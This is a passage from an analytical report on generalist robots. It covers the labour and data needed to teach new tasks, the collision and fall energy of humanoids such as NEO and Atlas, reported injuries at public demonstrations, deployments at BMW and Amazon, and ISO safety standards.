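2. In 199 episodes, the robot also had to move awkwardly placed bags before grasping them.
3. In 1,401 episodes, the bin held a dense, jumbled pile, as it would in production.

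Between rounds the team added 242 episodes that showed how to recover from mistakes, such as picking up two bags at once. People checked every recording and threw out the faulty ones, less than 5 per cent of the total. After each round the team fine-tuned π0.5 again on everything collected so far, and moved on only once the robot succeeded in at least 70 per cent of tests. The factory recordings came to 2,535 episodes, or about 10 hours.

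In the final test, the robot had to empty bins of 30 bags, with a minute for each bag. Zhu and colleagues write only that the results "did not meet expectations" and give no success rate, but we can estimate one from their breakdown of the errors. For each of the two runs under full production conditions, the percentages are multiples of one-thirteenth (7.7 and 23 per cent), which suggests 13 failures in 30 attempts, or about 57 per cent success. Twenty-six failures would also fit, but such a poor result seems unlikely given the earlier rounds.

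In 65 per cent of the failures, some of the contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23 per cent the robot took several bags at once. Many failures began when a camera had a poor view of the bag, so moving a camera might have helped more than collecting another thousand demonstrations.

The paper lists 15 contributors but not how long each worked. If five worked full time for the two weeks on site, they spent 400 hours, not counting the laboratory phase, to produce a robot that failed on nearly half the bags.

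A newer model might have done better. Ultra, in its account for Physical Intelligence, reports that its packing robots clearly improved with each model generation from π0 to π0.6. An easier job would also have helped. Siemens (2026) tested a wheeled robot from the company Humanoid at its Erlangen electronics factory, where the robot moved containers for human workers. The robot met its targets, with 60 moves an hour and more than 90 per cent success, probably in part because a container is easier to see and grip than a transparent bag.

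Siemens is now training another robot at Erlangen to open cartons and take out reels of electronic components, according to the Russian news report *Siemens создаёт ИИ-робота, который самостоятельно распаковывает поставки электронных компонентов* (2026). Operators are again teaching it by teleoperation, and Siemens has given no completion date. Each of the three handling jobs in Erlangen has therefore been a separate project.

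### Holson's two lists

Benjie Holson's 15 everyday tasks are a useful check on developers' claims because the developers didn't choose them. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* asks for an uncut video of a robot working by itself and allows it ten times as long as Holson took. One success earns a medal, so a medal shows that a robot can do the task but not that it can do it reliably.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company demonstrated 10 of the tasks in about three and a half months. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, using under nine hours of data for most tasks. Understanding AI reports that the robot needed 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours, to learn to turn a sock inside out. Across the tasks, the robot succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average and usually took four to ten times as long as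 a person. Scientific American counts 11 tasks, apparently including peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool that the rules forbade.

The general model did save work, because an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining solved none of the tasks when Physical Intelligence fine-tuned it. The company also says it made no special effort to raise the success rates. But Holson told Scientific American that a different table, lamp or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data. At that rate, if one kind of sock took eight hours of data, a reasonable variety of socks would take 80.

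In January 2026, Holson published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, fitting a duvet cover, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. As of September, Understanding AI reported no known announcement of a solution to any of them, and Holson's page lists no winners.

Bed-making is the closest to being achieved. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids spread and smooth a comforter while tidying a room in under two minutes, and Helix 2.5 later arranged pillows and duvets in rented homes. Holson also requires a top and a bottom sheet, which neither account mentions. Hammering seems further off, since Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids struggled with nails at an event in August. Most of the first list was completed in under four months,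 while the second has remained open for at least eight, though companies may have lost interest in the medals.

### Whether the hours are falling

| Project | Data for each task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens bag packing, from π0.5 | About 10 hours, plus some 900 laboratory episodes | About 57% (estimated) |
| Holson's tasks, from a model based on π0.6 | Under 9 hours for most | 52% on average |
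| Generalist's own tasks, with GEN-1 | About 1 hour | 99% on average |

GEN-1 appears to get a far better result with a tenth of the data. Generalist pretrained it on half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people and no robot data, so the model has to learn both the robot's body and the task from the single hour of robot data. In some of the company's tests, GEN-1 needed only a tenth of the task data to match its predecessor, released five months earlier.

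Part of the gap probably comes from who chose the tasks. Generalist could pick jobs that suited its robots, such as folding boxes, whereas Siemens had to pack the bag its customers receive. Generalist also attributes GEN-1's results to learning from experience, human guidance and changes in how the model runs, but it doesn't say how much staff time these took for each task.

Research groups often work with similarly small amounts of data. *FineVLA* (2026) used 50 demonstrations for each of 12 tabletop tasks, and *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) used 100 per task. According to *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), a robot at the Chinese company Xingdong Era turned a sock inside out after training on 32 per cent fewer samples than Physical Intelligence used, which would be about 120 demonstrations. The same short news item reports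 that the robot peeled an orange by hand, a task left over from Holson's first list, but nobody independent appears to have confirmed either result.

Some methods need no demonstrations of the new task. *DREAM* (2026) describes software that builds a digital copy of the robot's workspace, plans movements there and fine-tunes the model on the plans that work. So far it is meant for rigid objects on a table where little else moves, which rules out the sock and the Siemens bag. Coaching takes even less work when it succeeds. A Physical Intelligence researcher spent about half an hour rewording the instructions for an air-fryer task and raised the success rate from 5 to 95 per cent, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*.

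Hours per task can also understate the work if the task keeps changing. Galbot's pharmacy robot, which Understanding AI saw in May 2026, needs training for each new item. If a warehouse added 20 products a month and each took an hour of training, staff would spend 240 hours a year training the robot for the same job.

### What the hours leave out

Reported hours of data usually cover only the recordings. The Siemens episodes averaged 14 seconds, and after each one somebody had to put the bag and box back. If that took 30 seconds each time, the resets for all 2,535 episodes would have added about 21 hours, roughly twice the length of the recordings.

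Training takes more computer time than human time. *FineVLA* reports training on all 12 of its tasks together in about a day and a half on eight data-centre chips. But Siemens trained, tested and collected more data in repeated rounds, and each round delays the next.

Testing can take longer than teaching. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* gives each model only 20 attempts at each task, but a buyer who wants evidence of 99.9 per cent reliability needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At a minute per bag, that test would last about 50 hours, five times as long as the demonstrations from the factory. If the robot fails and the engineers retrain it, they have to start the count again.

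Siemens also fitted 3D-printed fingertips to the grippers, added light panels and built fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place. These made the task easier to learn, but a different job might need different equipment. It can also need new safety work, since a risk assessment for packing soft bags would not cover the same arms cutting open cartons with a knife.

Some of this work carries over to later tasks. A team that has built a good teleoperation system can reuse it, and Siemens's engineers would presumably need less than 400 hours to teach the same arms to pack a similar bag. The first task at a site is therefore a poor guide to how much work the tenth will take. Nobody has yet published the total labour for ten tasks in a row on the same robot, which would show how quickly the work per task falls.

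### When reassigning a robot pays

An owner will switch a robot to a new job if it can repay the cost of teaching before the job ends. If teaching costs *C* and the robot saves *s* for every hour it works, the job has to last at least

$$h = \frac{C}{s}$$

hours. The table assumes that the robot saves $10 an hour after the cost of human help, that an engineer costs $100 an hour and that a technician costs $50. These prices are invented, as are the labour hours, apart from the half-hour of coaching.

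| What the new task takes | Cost | Work needed to repay it | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hours of engineers' time | $40,000 | 4,000 hours | 500 |
| A technician's working week | $2,000 | 200 hours | 25 |
| An hour of demonstrations and four hours of set-up and testing, by a technician | $250 | 25 hours | About 3 |
| Half an hour of coaching by a technician | $25 | 2.5 hours | Less than 1 |

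If the project costs $40,000, the robot needs about two years of single shifts to repay it, so its owner will probably leave it in one job. At $2,000, the owner could move it to a new job each season. Owners would reassign robots freely once teaching cost less than the robot saves in a shift, which is $80 in this example. That buys about an hour and a half of a technician's time, which has to cover demonstrations, testing and safety checks. Collecting GEN-1's single hour of data would take up most of that time before any testing.

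Many jobs are also too small to fill a shift. The Erlangen factory receives 80 to 200 parcels a day, according to *Siemens создаёт ИИ-робота, который самостоятельно распаковывает поставки электронных компонентов*. If unpacking takes two minutes each, the robot has about two and a half to seven hours of work a day. On a quiet day it would stand idle for most of the shift unless it could do something else. A factory like this therefore has good reason to want the robot to do a second task, but little money to spend on teaching it.

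A vendor can spread the cost over many customers. If 100 factories needed the same $40,000 skill, each would pay $400, provided the skill worked in all of them without further training. Figure's results in 30 homes suggest that this is becoming realistic for some household jobs. Sharing the cost also weakens the argument that conventional machines already do most of the jobs worth a large training effort, because a job too small to automate for one factory may be worth automating for a hundred. Common jobs such as folding towels should become cheap to add long before unusual ones such as Siemens's bag. Householders have no technicians, so they would need something close to coaching to teach the robot anything the vendor hasn't.

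Faster teaching would also change the safety work. During a two-week project, engineers work beside the robot and may notice a hazard that nobody had listed. If an owner could teach the same job in half an hour, a two-day risk assessment would become the longest part of the switch, and some owners would be tempted to skip it.

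## Whether physical weakness confines robots

Easier teaching only helps with jobs that a robot's body can do. Sceptics count weak bodies among the limits that keep robots narrow, but "weak" can mean that a robot lifts little, moves slowly, has clumsy hands, runs only briefly, wears out soon or falls over easily. These weaknesses differ in whether they mainly keep a robot from doing useful work or from hurting people.

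### Four current humanoids

1X's NEO is a light robot for the home, and Unitree's G1 is a small humanoid about as tall as a nine-year-old. Boston Dynamics builds Atlas for factories and warehouses, and Figure sells its Figure 03 for homes and workplaces. The numbers below, from 1X's *NEO*, Unitree, Boston Dynamics (2026) and Figure, are the makers' own claims, not independent measurements.

| | NEO | G1 | Atlas | Figure 03 |
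|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 30 kg | 35 kg | 90 kg | 61 kg |
| Height | 1.68 m | 1.32 m | 1.90 m | 1.73 m |
| Load | 8 kg arm payload, 25 kg carried | 2 to 3 kg per arm | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg briefly | 20 kg |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s | Not given | Not given | 1.2 m/s |
| Hands | 22 independent movements each | Optional, with three fingers | Touch sensors in fingers and palm | Touch sensors in fingertips |
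| Battery life | 4 hours | About 2 hours | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | 5 hours |

A pile of shirts or a stack of plates weighs less than 8 kg, so weakness doesn't prevent most of the folding, packing and tidying that generalist robots have attempted so far. The G1 is much weaker, with a limit of 2 kg, about the weight of a large bottle of milk. Software can help a little by making the robot hold loads close to its body, which puts less strain on the shoulder, but it can't make the motors stronger. An owner who needs to move 30 kg parts has to buy a stronger robot, such as Atlas.

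Motor speed rarely limits how fast robots work. NEO's hands can move at 8 metres a second, but Galbot's pharmacy robot took about 40 seconds to move each box when Understanding AI saw it. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. The robot presumably spent most of those 40 seconds perceiving, planning and moving cautiously, and better software can shorten all three.

### Weakness that makers choose

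Some of NEO's physical limits are there for safety. Its motors pull on cords, which 1X calls tendons, to move light limbs that carry little momentum. A soft polymer lattice covers the body, and the joints have no gaps that could trap a finger. 1X also lists a head injury criterion below 250. Car-safety engineers calculate this score from how sharply a blow accelerates the head, but 1X doesn't state in the specification what kind of blow it tested.

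A robot strong enough for hard physical work probably endangers the people near it, as The Economist notes in the article carried by Hindustan Times. Boston Dynamics makes Atlas strong anyway and lists "human detection" and "fenceless guarding" among its safety features. In ISO 12100's terms, NEO relies more on inherently safe design and Atlas more on safeguards, which protect people only if the sensors and software work every time.

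The motive for a design isn't always so clear. In its announcement of Figure 03, Figure describes the robot's soft textiles and the foam at its pinch points as safety improvements. The robot also weighs 9 per cent less than its predecessor, which Figure says makes it easier to manoeuvre around a house. But its actuators, the motor units that move the joints, can run twice as fast so that it can pick and place items more quickly, and an arm moving twice as fast hits with four times the energy.

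### The energy of a collision

A moving robot's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. For NEO at walking pace, this gives

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 30 \times 1.4^2 \approx 29 \text{ joules},$$

about the energy of a 3 kg weight dropped from a height of 1 metre. A 70 kg person walking at the same speed has more than twice as much.

Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August 2026. 凤凰网's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its mass as 55 kg. Its average speed was 11.3 metres a second, so its energy was

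$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 55 \times 11.3^2 \approx 3{,}500 \text{ joules},$$

about 120 times NEO's. The robot would gain the same energy by falling from a height of 6.5 metres. Its peak energy was higher still, because it began the race from a standstill.

The mass is approximate. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) gives the same 55 kg for the previous year's version. In 凤凰网's *天工机器人百米赛是如何跑出8.86秒的？* (2026), the developer's chief technology officer, Tang Jian, says that the team has since made the body lighter. Even if it lost a fifth of its mass, the energy would be about 2,800 joules. The energy is similar for Bolt, another sprinting humanoid. China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026) reports a mass of 75 kg and a peak speed of 10 metres a second, which works out to 3,750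 joules.

Speed accounts for most of the gap in kinetic energy between Tiangong Ultra and NEO. Tiangong Ultra has less than twice NEO's mass but moves eight times as fast, and the difference in speed alone multiplies the energy by about 65. 1X lists a maximum running speed of 6.2 metres a second for NEO, at which it would have about 580 joules, 20 times its energy at a walk. The same motors produce both speeds, so NEO's software determines whether it walks or runs through a kitchen.

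Energy is only a rough guide to injury. If a robot pins someone against a wall, the average force is the energy divided by the distance over which the robot stops. For NEO's 29 joules, that is nearly 3,000 newtons over 1 cm and about 600 over 5 cm, which is why padding helps. The area of contact also matters, since a blow from an elbow concentrates the force. Even with the body standing still, 1 kg of NEO's arm and hand moving at the listed 8 metres a second would have 32 joules, slightly more than the whole robot has at walking pace.

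### Why a falling robot is dangerous with its power cut

Tiangong Ultra's developer more than tripled the robot's speed in sixteen months, from a peak of 12 kilometres an hour at the 2025 half-marathon to an average of about 40 in the sprint. Tang credits stronger and faster joints, a battery that releases a large current quickly, a lower running posture and better control software. Stopping is harder, as AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) shows in its account of the next day's final, which the same model won in 8.64 seconds. Several runners, including the winner, hit a padded barrier after the finish, staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers, and almost all left on stretchers. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told CNA that such falls raise the more difficult question of whether robots can stop safely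 and recover from mistakes.

Cutting the power makes a standing humanoid fall, because it balances by making constant small corrections with its motors. Gravity supplies the energy, roughly the robot's weight multiplied by the height of its centre of mass:

$$E = mgh.$$

If the centre of mass is halfway up the body, a fall releases about 250 joules for NEO, 520 for Figure 03 and 840 for Atlas. Even NEO, the lightest of the four, releases more than eight times as much energy in a fall as its kinetic energy at walking pace.

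A fall is also fast. If the robot topples like a stiff rod of length *L* pivoting at its feet, its head reaches the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL},$$

or about 7 metres a second for NEO. Mass doesn't appear in this formula, so a light robot's head comes down just as fast as a heavy one's of the same height. A real robot's knees may fold first, and a standing person would meet it partway through the fall, so these figures are upper estimates.

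1X designed NEO's joints to give way easily when pushed, which protects anyone an arm bumps into. But the same design probably makes the robot less safe when its motors stop, since a leg that gives way easily is likely to fold sooner under the robot's weight.

Software can reduce the danger while the power is on. A robot that crouches before it switches off has less far to fall, and better balance means fewer falls. A wheeled base is more dependable because the robot can stand still without using its motors. Laboratories can also hang the robot from a frame called a gantry. MIT records that a G1 bought for research came with one, but without the straps to attach the robot to it. A gantry makes falls much less dangerous but keeps the robot in one place.

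Switching off the motors also leaves the battery charged. NEO's holds 842 watt-hours, or about 3 million joules, some of which can be released as fire if a cell fails. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes heating a cell until it failed and reports that the pack contained the flames. A fire like those at the race would be far more serious in a bedroom.

### Batteries, hands and wear

Short battery life limits robots' work less than the figures in the table suggest, and it was not intended as a safety measure. Atlas walks to a charging station and swaps its own battery in three minutes. Heavy lifting drains a battery in two hours, but Atlas would still be available about 98 per cent of the time. Charging takes an hour and a half, so a spare would be ready before the robot needed it. NEO needs six minutes of charging for each hour of work, which would allow nearly 22 hours of work a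 day.

Makers are also improving the batteries. OODA Loop's *Figure unveils fireproof humanoid robot battery with 94% more energy capacity* reports that Figure's newest battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Agility wants its next Digit to work more than 20 hours a day, but the company has yet to demonstrate this. Batteries still limit work far from a charger, such as on a farm or a building site. A larger battery makes the robot heavier, which uses more power and makes a collision or a fall worse.

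Hands are a more serious limit. Figure says that its fingertip sensors can register a force of three grams, enough to detect when an object starts to slip. The company developed the sensors itself because it found that those on the market couldn't withstand real use. According to The Economist, the best robot hands now match human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, points out that people can easily find a single grain of sand by touch or feel a small difference in temperature. Better software can make more use of the data from a hand's sensors, but it can't supply tactile information that they don't record.

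Good hands also add to a robot's price. The basic G1 starts at $16,000 and has no working hands. MIT's G1, a research version with three-fingered hands, had a quoted price of $60,000. The research version also has extra joints and a more powerful computer, so the hands account for only part of the difference.

1X rates NEO's tendons for 2 million load cycles at the normal load, but only 100,000 at three times that load. If a tendon went through one cycle every five seconds for eight hours a day, it would last nearly a year at the normal load and about 17 days at the higher one. A software update could let NEO pull harder, but the owner would then have to pay for more repairs.

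Makers can't easily prevent such wear, so some make repairs quick. 1X lists a one-day service for replacing tendons, and The Decoder reports that an owner can replace any of Atlas's limbs in under five minutes. Unitree's warranty on the basic G1 lasts eight months. A factory that wants a machine to run for years would have reason to hesitate over such a short warranty, though it doesn't prove that the robot breaks soon.

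### Falling prices

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to The Economist. Some of the fall probably came from a change in what people bought, because the 2025 average isn't far above the price of the small G1. Larger robots have become cheaper too. Righetti's laboratory has the skeleton of a humanoid that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent from a big Chinese manufacturer now costs around $50,000. Feng reports in the South China Morning Post that a 1.7-metre research humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech costs 299,000 yuan ($41,200).

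Fortune (2025) gives the price of NEO, a home robot, as $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. Figure now casts, moulds and stamps many parts that it used to machine individually, and says this makes Figure 03 dramatically cheaper to build, but it doesn't give the cost. Figure's first production line can make up to 12,000 robots a year.

Jacobs reports that the machine is only about a fifth of the cost of deployment, so a 72 per cent fall in its price would cut a factory's total by about 14 per cent. A household that buys a light robot and changes nothing in the house would save a much larger share of its total cost. Falling prices could therefore widen the range of places where robots are used, particularly homes, sooner than the range of tasks they do. They also bring more robots close to people who have no training in working beside them.

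### Injuries and near misses

The OECD and the AI Incident Database collect press reports of harm involving AI systems. Seven of their entries from 2025 and 2026 concern humanoids that hit, grabbed or lunged at people. The OECD's summaries are AI-generated, so the details may be inaccurate.

The most serious injury in these entries happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, China. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a Unitree humanoid performing martial arts kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth, and her family settled with the museum's operator. In Xinjiang, a robot that was probably a G1 had kicked a boy in the abdomen during a similar show. According to the AI Incident Database, there were no clear barriers, and his mother said he was not seriously harmed.

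Dancing robots have hurt people too. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a robot in a shopping mall that struck a child in the face and continued its routine. Another robot collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026). In OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), a G1 kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements.

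Two of the entries are near misses. In Tianjin, a Unitree H1 lunged at a festival-goer who had offered it a handshake, according to OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025). In Xi'an, a dancing robot hugged a student after drone signals interfered with it, according to OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026).

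Nobody has published how many hours humanoids spend near people, so we can't calculate an injury rate from these cases. The press is also more likely to report a kicked child than a bruised warehouse worker. But the cases show that a robot that is nearly useless for heavy work can still hurt someone. The G1's arms can hold only 2 or 3 kg, but its legs have to support and balance its whole body. Unitree lists a maximum knee torque of 90 newton-metres. If the lower leg is about 0.3 metres long, the knee can push the foot forward with about 300 newtons, roughly the weight of a 30 kg object. The momentum of a swinging leg would add to the force of a kick.

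Most of these robots were also doing extremely narrow work. According to The Economist, Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, uses the term "blind gymnast" for a robot that can't adapt its practised routine when a wall or a small child gets in the way. But the G1's depth camera and laser scanner already give it the hardware needed to detect a nearby child. Software that used these sensors to stop a kick would make the robot safer, and detecting people would also make it more useful in a home.

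### Limits on work and limits on harm

| Limit | Effect on useful work | Effect on harm | What software can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Excludes heavy lifting | Weak arms crush less, but kicks and falls remain dangerous | Posture, and overloads that wear parts out |
| Speed | Lowers output | Reduces the energy of every collision | Any speed up to what the motors allow |
| Hands and touch | Exclude much delicate work | Keep the robot away from some dangerous tools | Use of existing sensors |
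| Battery life | Matters mainly far from a charger | Very little | Small savings in power |
| Durability | Raises the cost of long, heavy use | Very little, and a broken part can cause a fall | Gentler movements |
| Stability | Restricts work on stairs and uneven floors | Poor stability adds to it | Balance, and crouching before a shutdown |

Hands and durability restrict useful work the most, and improving them substantially requires new parts. Mass and speed matter most for harm. Software can't make a robot heavier, so a light body protects people reliably until the owner buys another machine. A speed cap in software lasts only until the vendor raises it or someone bypasses it. A single update could therefore make collisions much more dangerous while leaving the robot as clumsy as before. The motors still limit speed, and NEO's limit is fairly low. At its top running speed, NEO would have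 about a sixth of the sprinting robot's kinetic energy.

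## Where robots are deployed and which rules keep them there

Most humanoids go to buyers who use little of what the robots' bodies or models can do. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The table shows Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments by use, with approximate numbers of robots calculated from each use's share.

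| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, data collection and research | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance, including unstaffed pharmacies | About 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

The published shares include no separate figure for homes. Factories and warehouses together received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. By comparison, companies install more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds each year, and Market Business News reports that about five million were operating in 2025.

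Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 differ. Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), while IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives more than 18,000. Part of the gap comes from Unitree, whose total is 4,200 according to Omdia and more than 5,500 according to the company itself (CGTN, 2026). The split by use is less uncertain, with IDC placing over 85 per cent of the year's deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

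Humanoid shipment figures don't show how many robots are working. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand are working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Shipments are also a poor count of generalist robots because they include humanoids that replay a dance routine and leave out two-armed machines such as Ultra's, which run on a general model but aren't humanoid.

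Liu reports in *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* that Chinese companies made about 90 per cent of the humanoids shipped in 2025, and the US has since banned new imports. American makers have much smaller fleets. IDC data reported by IT Brief Australia put the 2025 shipments of Figure, Agility and Apptronik in the tens, although Jacobs writes that Agility had deployed hundreds of its Digit robots.

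Agility's accounts fit the lower number better. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, with no robot sales, and Nexithon Technologies reports that its flagship customer had three robots. But those few robots seem to work. *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company claims more than 65,000 hours of operation, roughly what one full-time employee would work in 32 years. The robots have moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO.

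### One job at BMW

The best-documented factory job for a humanoid was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Figure 02, the predecessor of Figure 03, took sheet-metal parts from racks and bins and placed three at a time on a welding fixture, each within 5 millimetres of its target. Conventional robot arms then welded the parts. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) reports that over ten months the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Two robots took part, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

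BMW describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. A single robot on that schedule would run for about 2,150 hours in ten months, compared with the actual 1,250, so the robots were in full operation for only part of the period. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* mentions six months of daily running, which fits the lower total much better.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, one for each car. The average is therefore

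$$\frac{1{,}250 \times 3{,}600}{30{,}000} = 150\ \text{seconds per cycle},$$

compared with the 84 seconds that the job required. The robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the line, so they weren't necessarily slow. Figure also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles and to have no human interventions in a shift. At 150 seconds a cycle, a robot that only just met the first target would still misload two or three times in ten hours, and to meet the second it would have to correct those errors by itself. Figure published these targets but not the results. It does say that the forearm was the part that failed most often, and that it redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03.

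BMW's body shop was an unusually favourable setting. The company chose it because it was already highly automated, with transport robots delivering most of the parts, and because its staff were used to new machines. Even so, BMW lists additional barriers and partitions, and better 5G coverage, among the pilot's lessons. The movements caused little trouble, and the step from the laboratory to stable shifts went faster than BMW expected. The company instead stresses how early it had to involve the people responsible for IT, workplace safety and logistics.

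Figure has retired its Figure 02 robots, and in early 2026 BMW was still evaluating uses for Figure 03. BMW's next pilot is in Leipzig, Germany, with AEON, a wheeled humanoid made by Hexagon. BMW planned to start the full pilot in summer 2026 and to try AEON in both battery assembly and exterior parts production. This pilot goes further than the one at Spartanburg because BMW wants to test whether one robot can be useful in several jobs.

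### A machine for filling shelves

Amazon's Vulcan handles a far greater variety of objects than Figure 02 did, but its job is just as fixed. It puts goods into fabric shelving units called pods and takes them out. Amazon said in 2025 that Vulcan could handle about 75 per cent of the types of item in its warehouses, at about the speed of an employee. It works mainly on the top rows, which people need a step ladder to reach, and the rows just above the floor. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Unveils Robot That Can Pick and Stow Items By Touch*, Vulcan was fully operational in only one warehouse at launch, in Spokane, Washington, while Amazon tested a separate version in Hamburg.

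*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a stowing system in which a person at a separate station checks each item for damage, keeps back liquids and other unsuitable goods, and places the rest on a conveyor that feeds three robot workcells. People and robots share the building and the job, but in normal operation nobody needs to reach into the space where the arm moves. This layout largely reconciles Amazon's statement that Vulcan "works alongside our employees" with accounts of a robot in an area without people.

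Hudson and colleagues chose several specialised machines over fewer general ones. One turns each item the right way round, another pulls aside the elastic bands across the shelf, and an arm with small conveyor belts in its gripper pushes the item in. The target was 300 items an hour, or 12 seconds each. Fetching an item from the buffer takes about eight seconds and opening the bands takes up to three, so a single robot doing every step in turn would have about one second left to make space and insert the item. Separate machines can work at the same time, and the team also found them more reliable.

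By May 2025 the system had stowed more than 500,000 items. It uses learned models to judge the available space and which movement is likely to succeed, but it chooses from a fixed set of movements, so it isn't a generalist robot in the full sense. In a large warehouse, a generalist would have to compete with systems like this one. A buyer with a million kinds of product needs a robot that can handle new objects, but if the shelves need filling 20 hours a day, the buyer gains nothing from a robot that can also do unrelated tasks such as folding towels.

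### NEO and the home

1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025 and promised the first home deliveries in 2026, but there is little evidence that any robots have reached paying customers' homes. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company's new Californian factory is in production and that 1X plans to supply the first private customers by the end of 2026. The factory's early robots went to internal testing, including a home-testing programme, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Contrary Research's *1X* says that "initial consumer deployments" have started, but gives no number. In late September 2026, Market Business News still described NEO as available for pre-order.

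NEO's first owners will get a robot that can do few tasks on its own. The Robot Report lists opening doors for guests, fetching things and turning off the lights. For an unfamiliar chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset. SmartMania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, explains that the employee can't connect until the owner gives permission, and that lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. Owners can also operate the robot themselves with a headset. 1X has also chosen to block cooking entirely at first.

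1X has not published what share of NEO's tasks or hours depends on remote help. In an early press trial, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was controlling every movement, so these problems came from the robot's body and the remote control, not from its AI model.

In a home, no integrator puts up partitions. 1X relies instead on NEO's light body, on blocking certain tasks, and on letting the owner mark rooms as off limits. If the company delivers on schedule, NEO will work among untrained people while factories still keep much better-tested humanoids behind barriers.

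### What the safety standards require

The main safety standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, and ISO published new editions of both in 2025. Part 1 is for the manufacturer and covers the robot, including how it must stop. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that installs the robot, and covers the whole application: the arm, its gripper, the objects it handles and the space around it. Hazards depend on the job as well as the arm, so the 2025 edition treats safe collaboration with people as a feature of the application, not of the robot.

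ISO 10218 doesn't always require a fence. People can share the space if the robot slows down and stops as they approach, or if any contact stays below set limits of force and pressure. The new edition took much of this guidance from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which limits sustained force on the chest to 140 newtons. A robot with NEO's mass that pinned someone at walking pace and took 5 centimetres to stop would exert about 600 newtons. It would have to move at about half that speed to stay under the limit. A fence therefore lets a factory run its robots faster, which is a commercial reason to keep it even where the rules would allow the factory to remove it.

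The Swiss company Embodied AI designed its wheeled humanoid, AIR, to ISO/TS 15066 so that it could work beside people, according to a company press release (Embodied AI, 2026). The robot keeps its motors in its torso and moves its light arms with tendons. The company is still testing it with manufacturers and plans to obtain the EU's CE safety marking in 2027.

Legged humanoids lack an equivalent standard. ISO 25785-1, which is still a draft, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including those that balance on wheels. The main difficulty is that these robots fall when they lose power. Until ISO publishes it, makers of walking humanoids can follow general rules such as ISO 12100 but have no agreed method for stopping one safely. Factories therefore have good reason to keep people out of falling range. BMW doesn't explain its extra barriers, but the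 risk of a fall would be enough to justify them.

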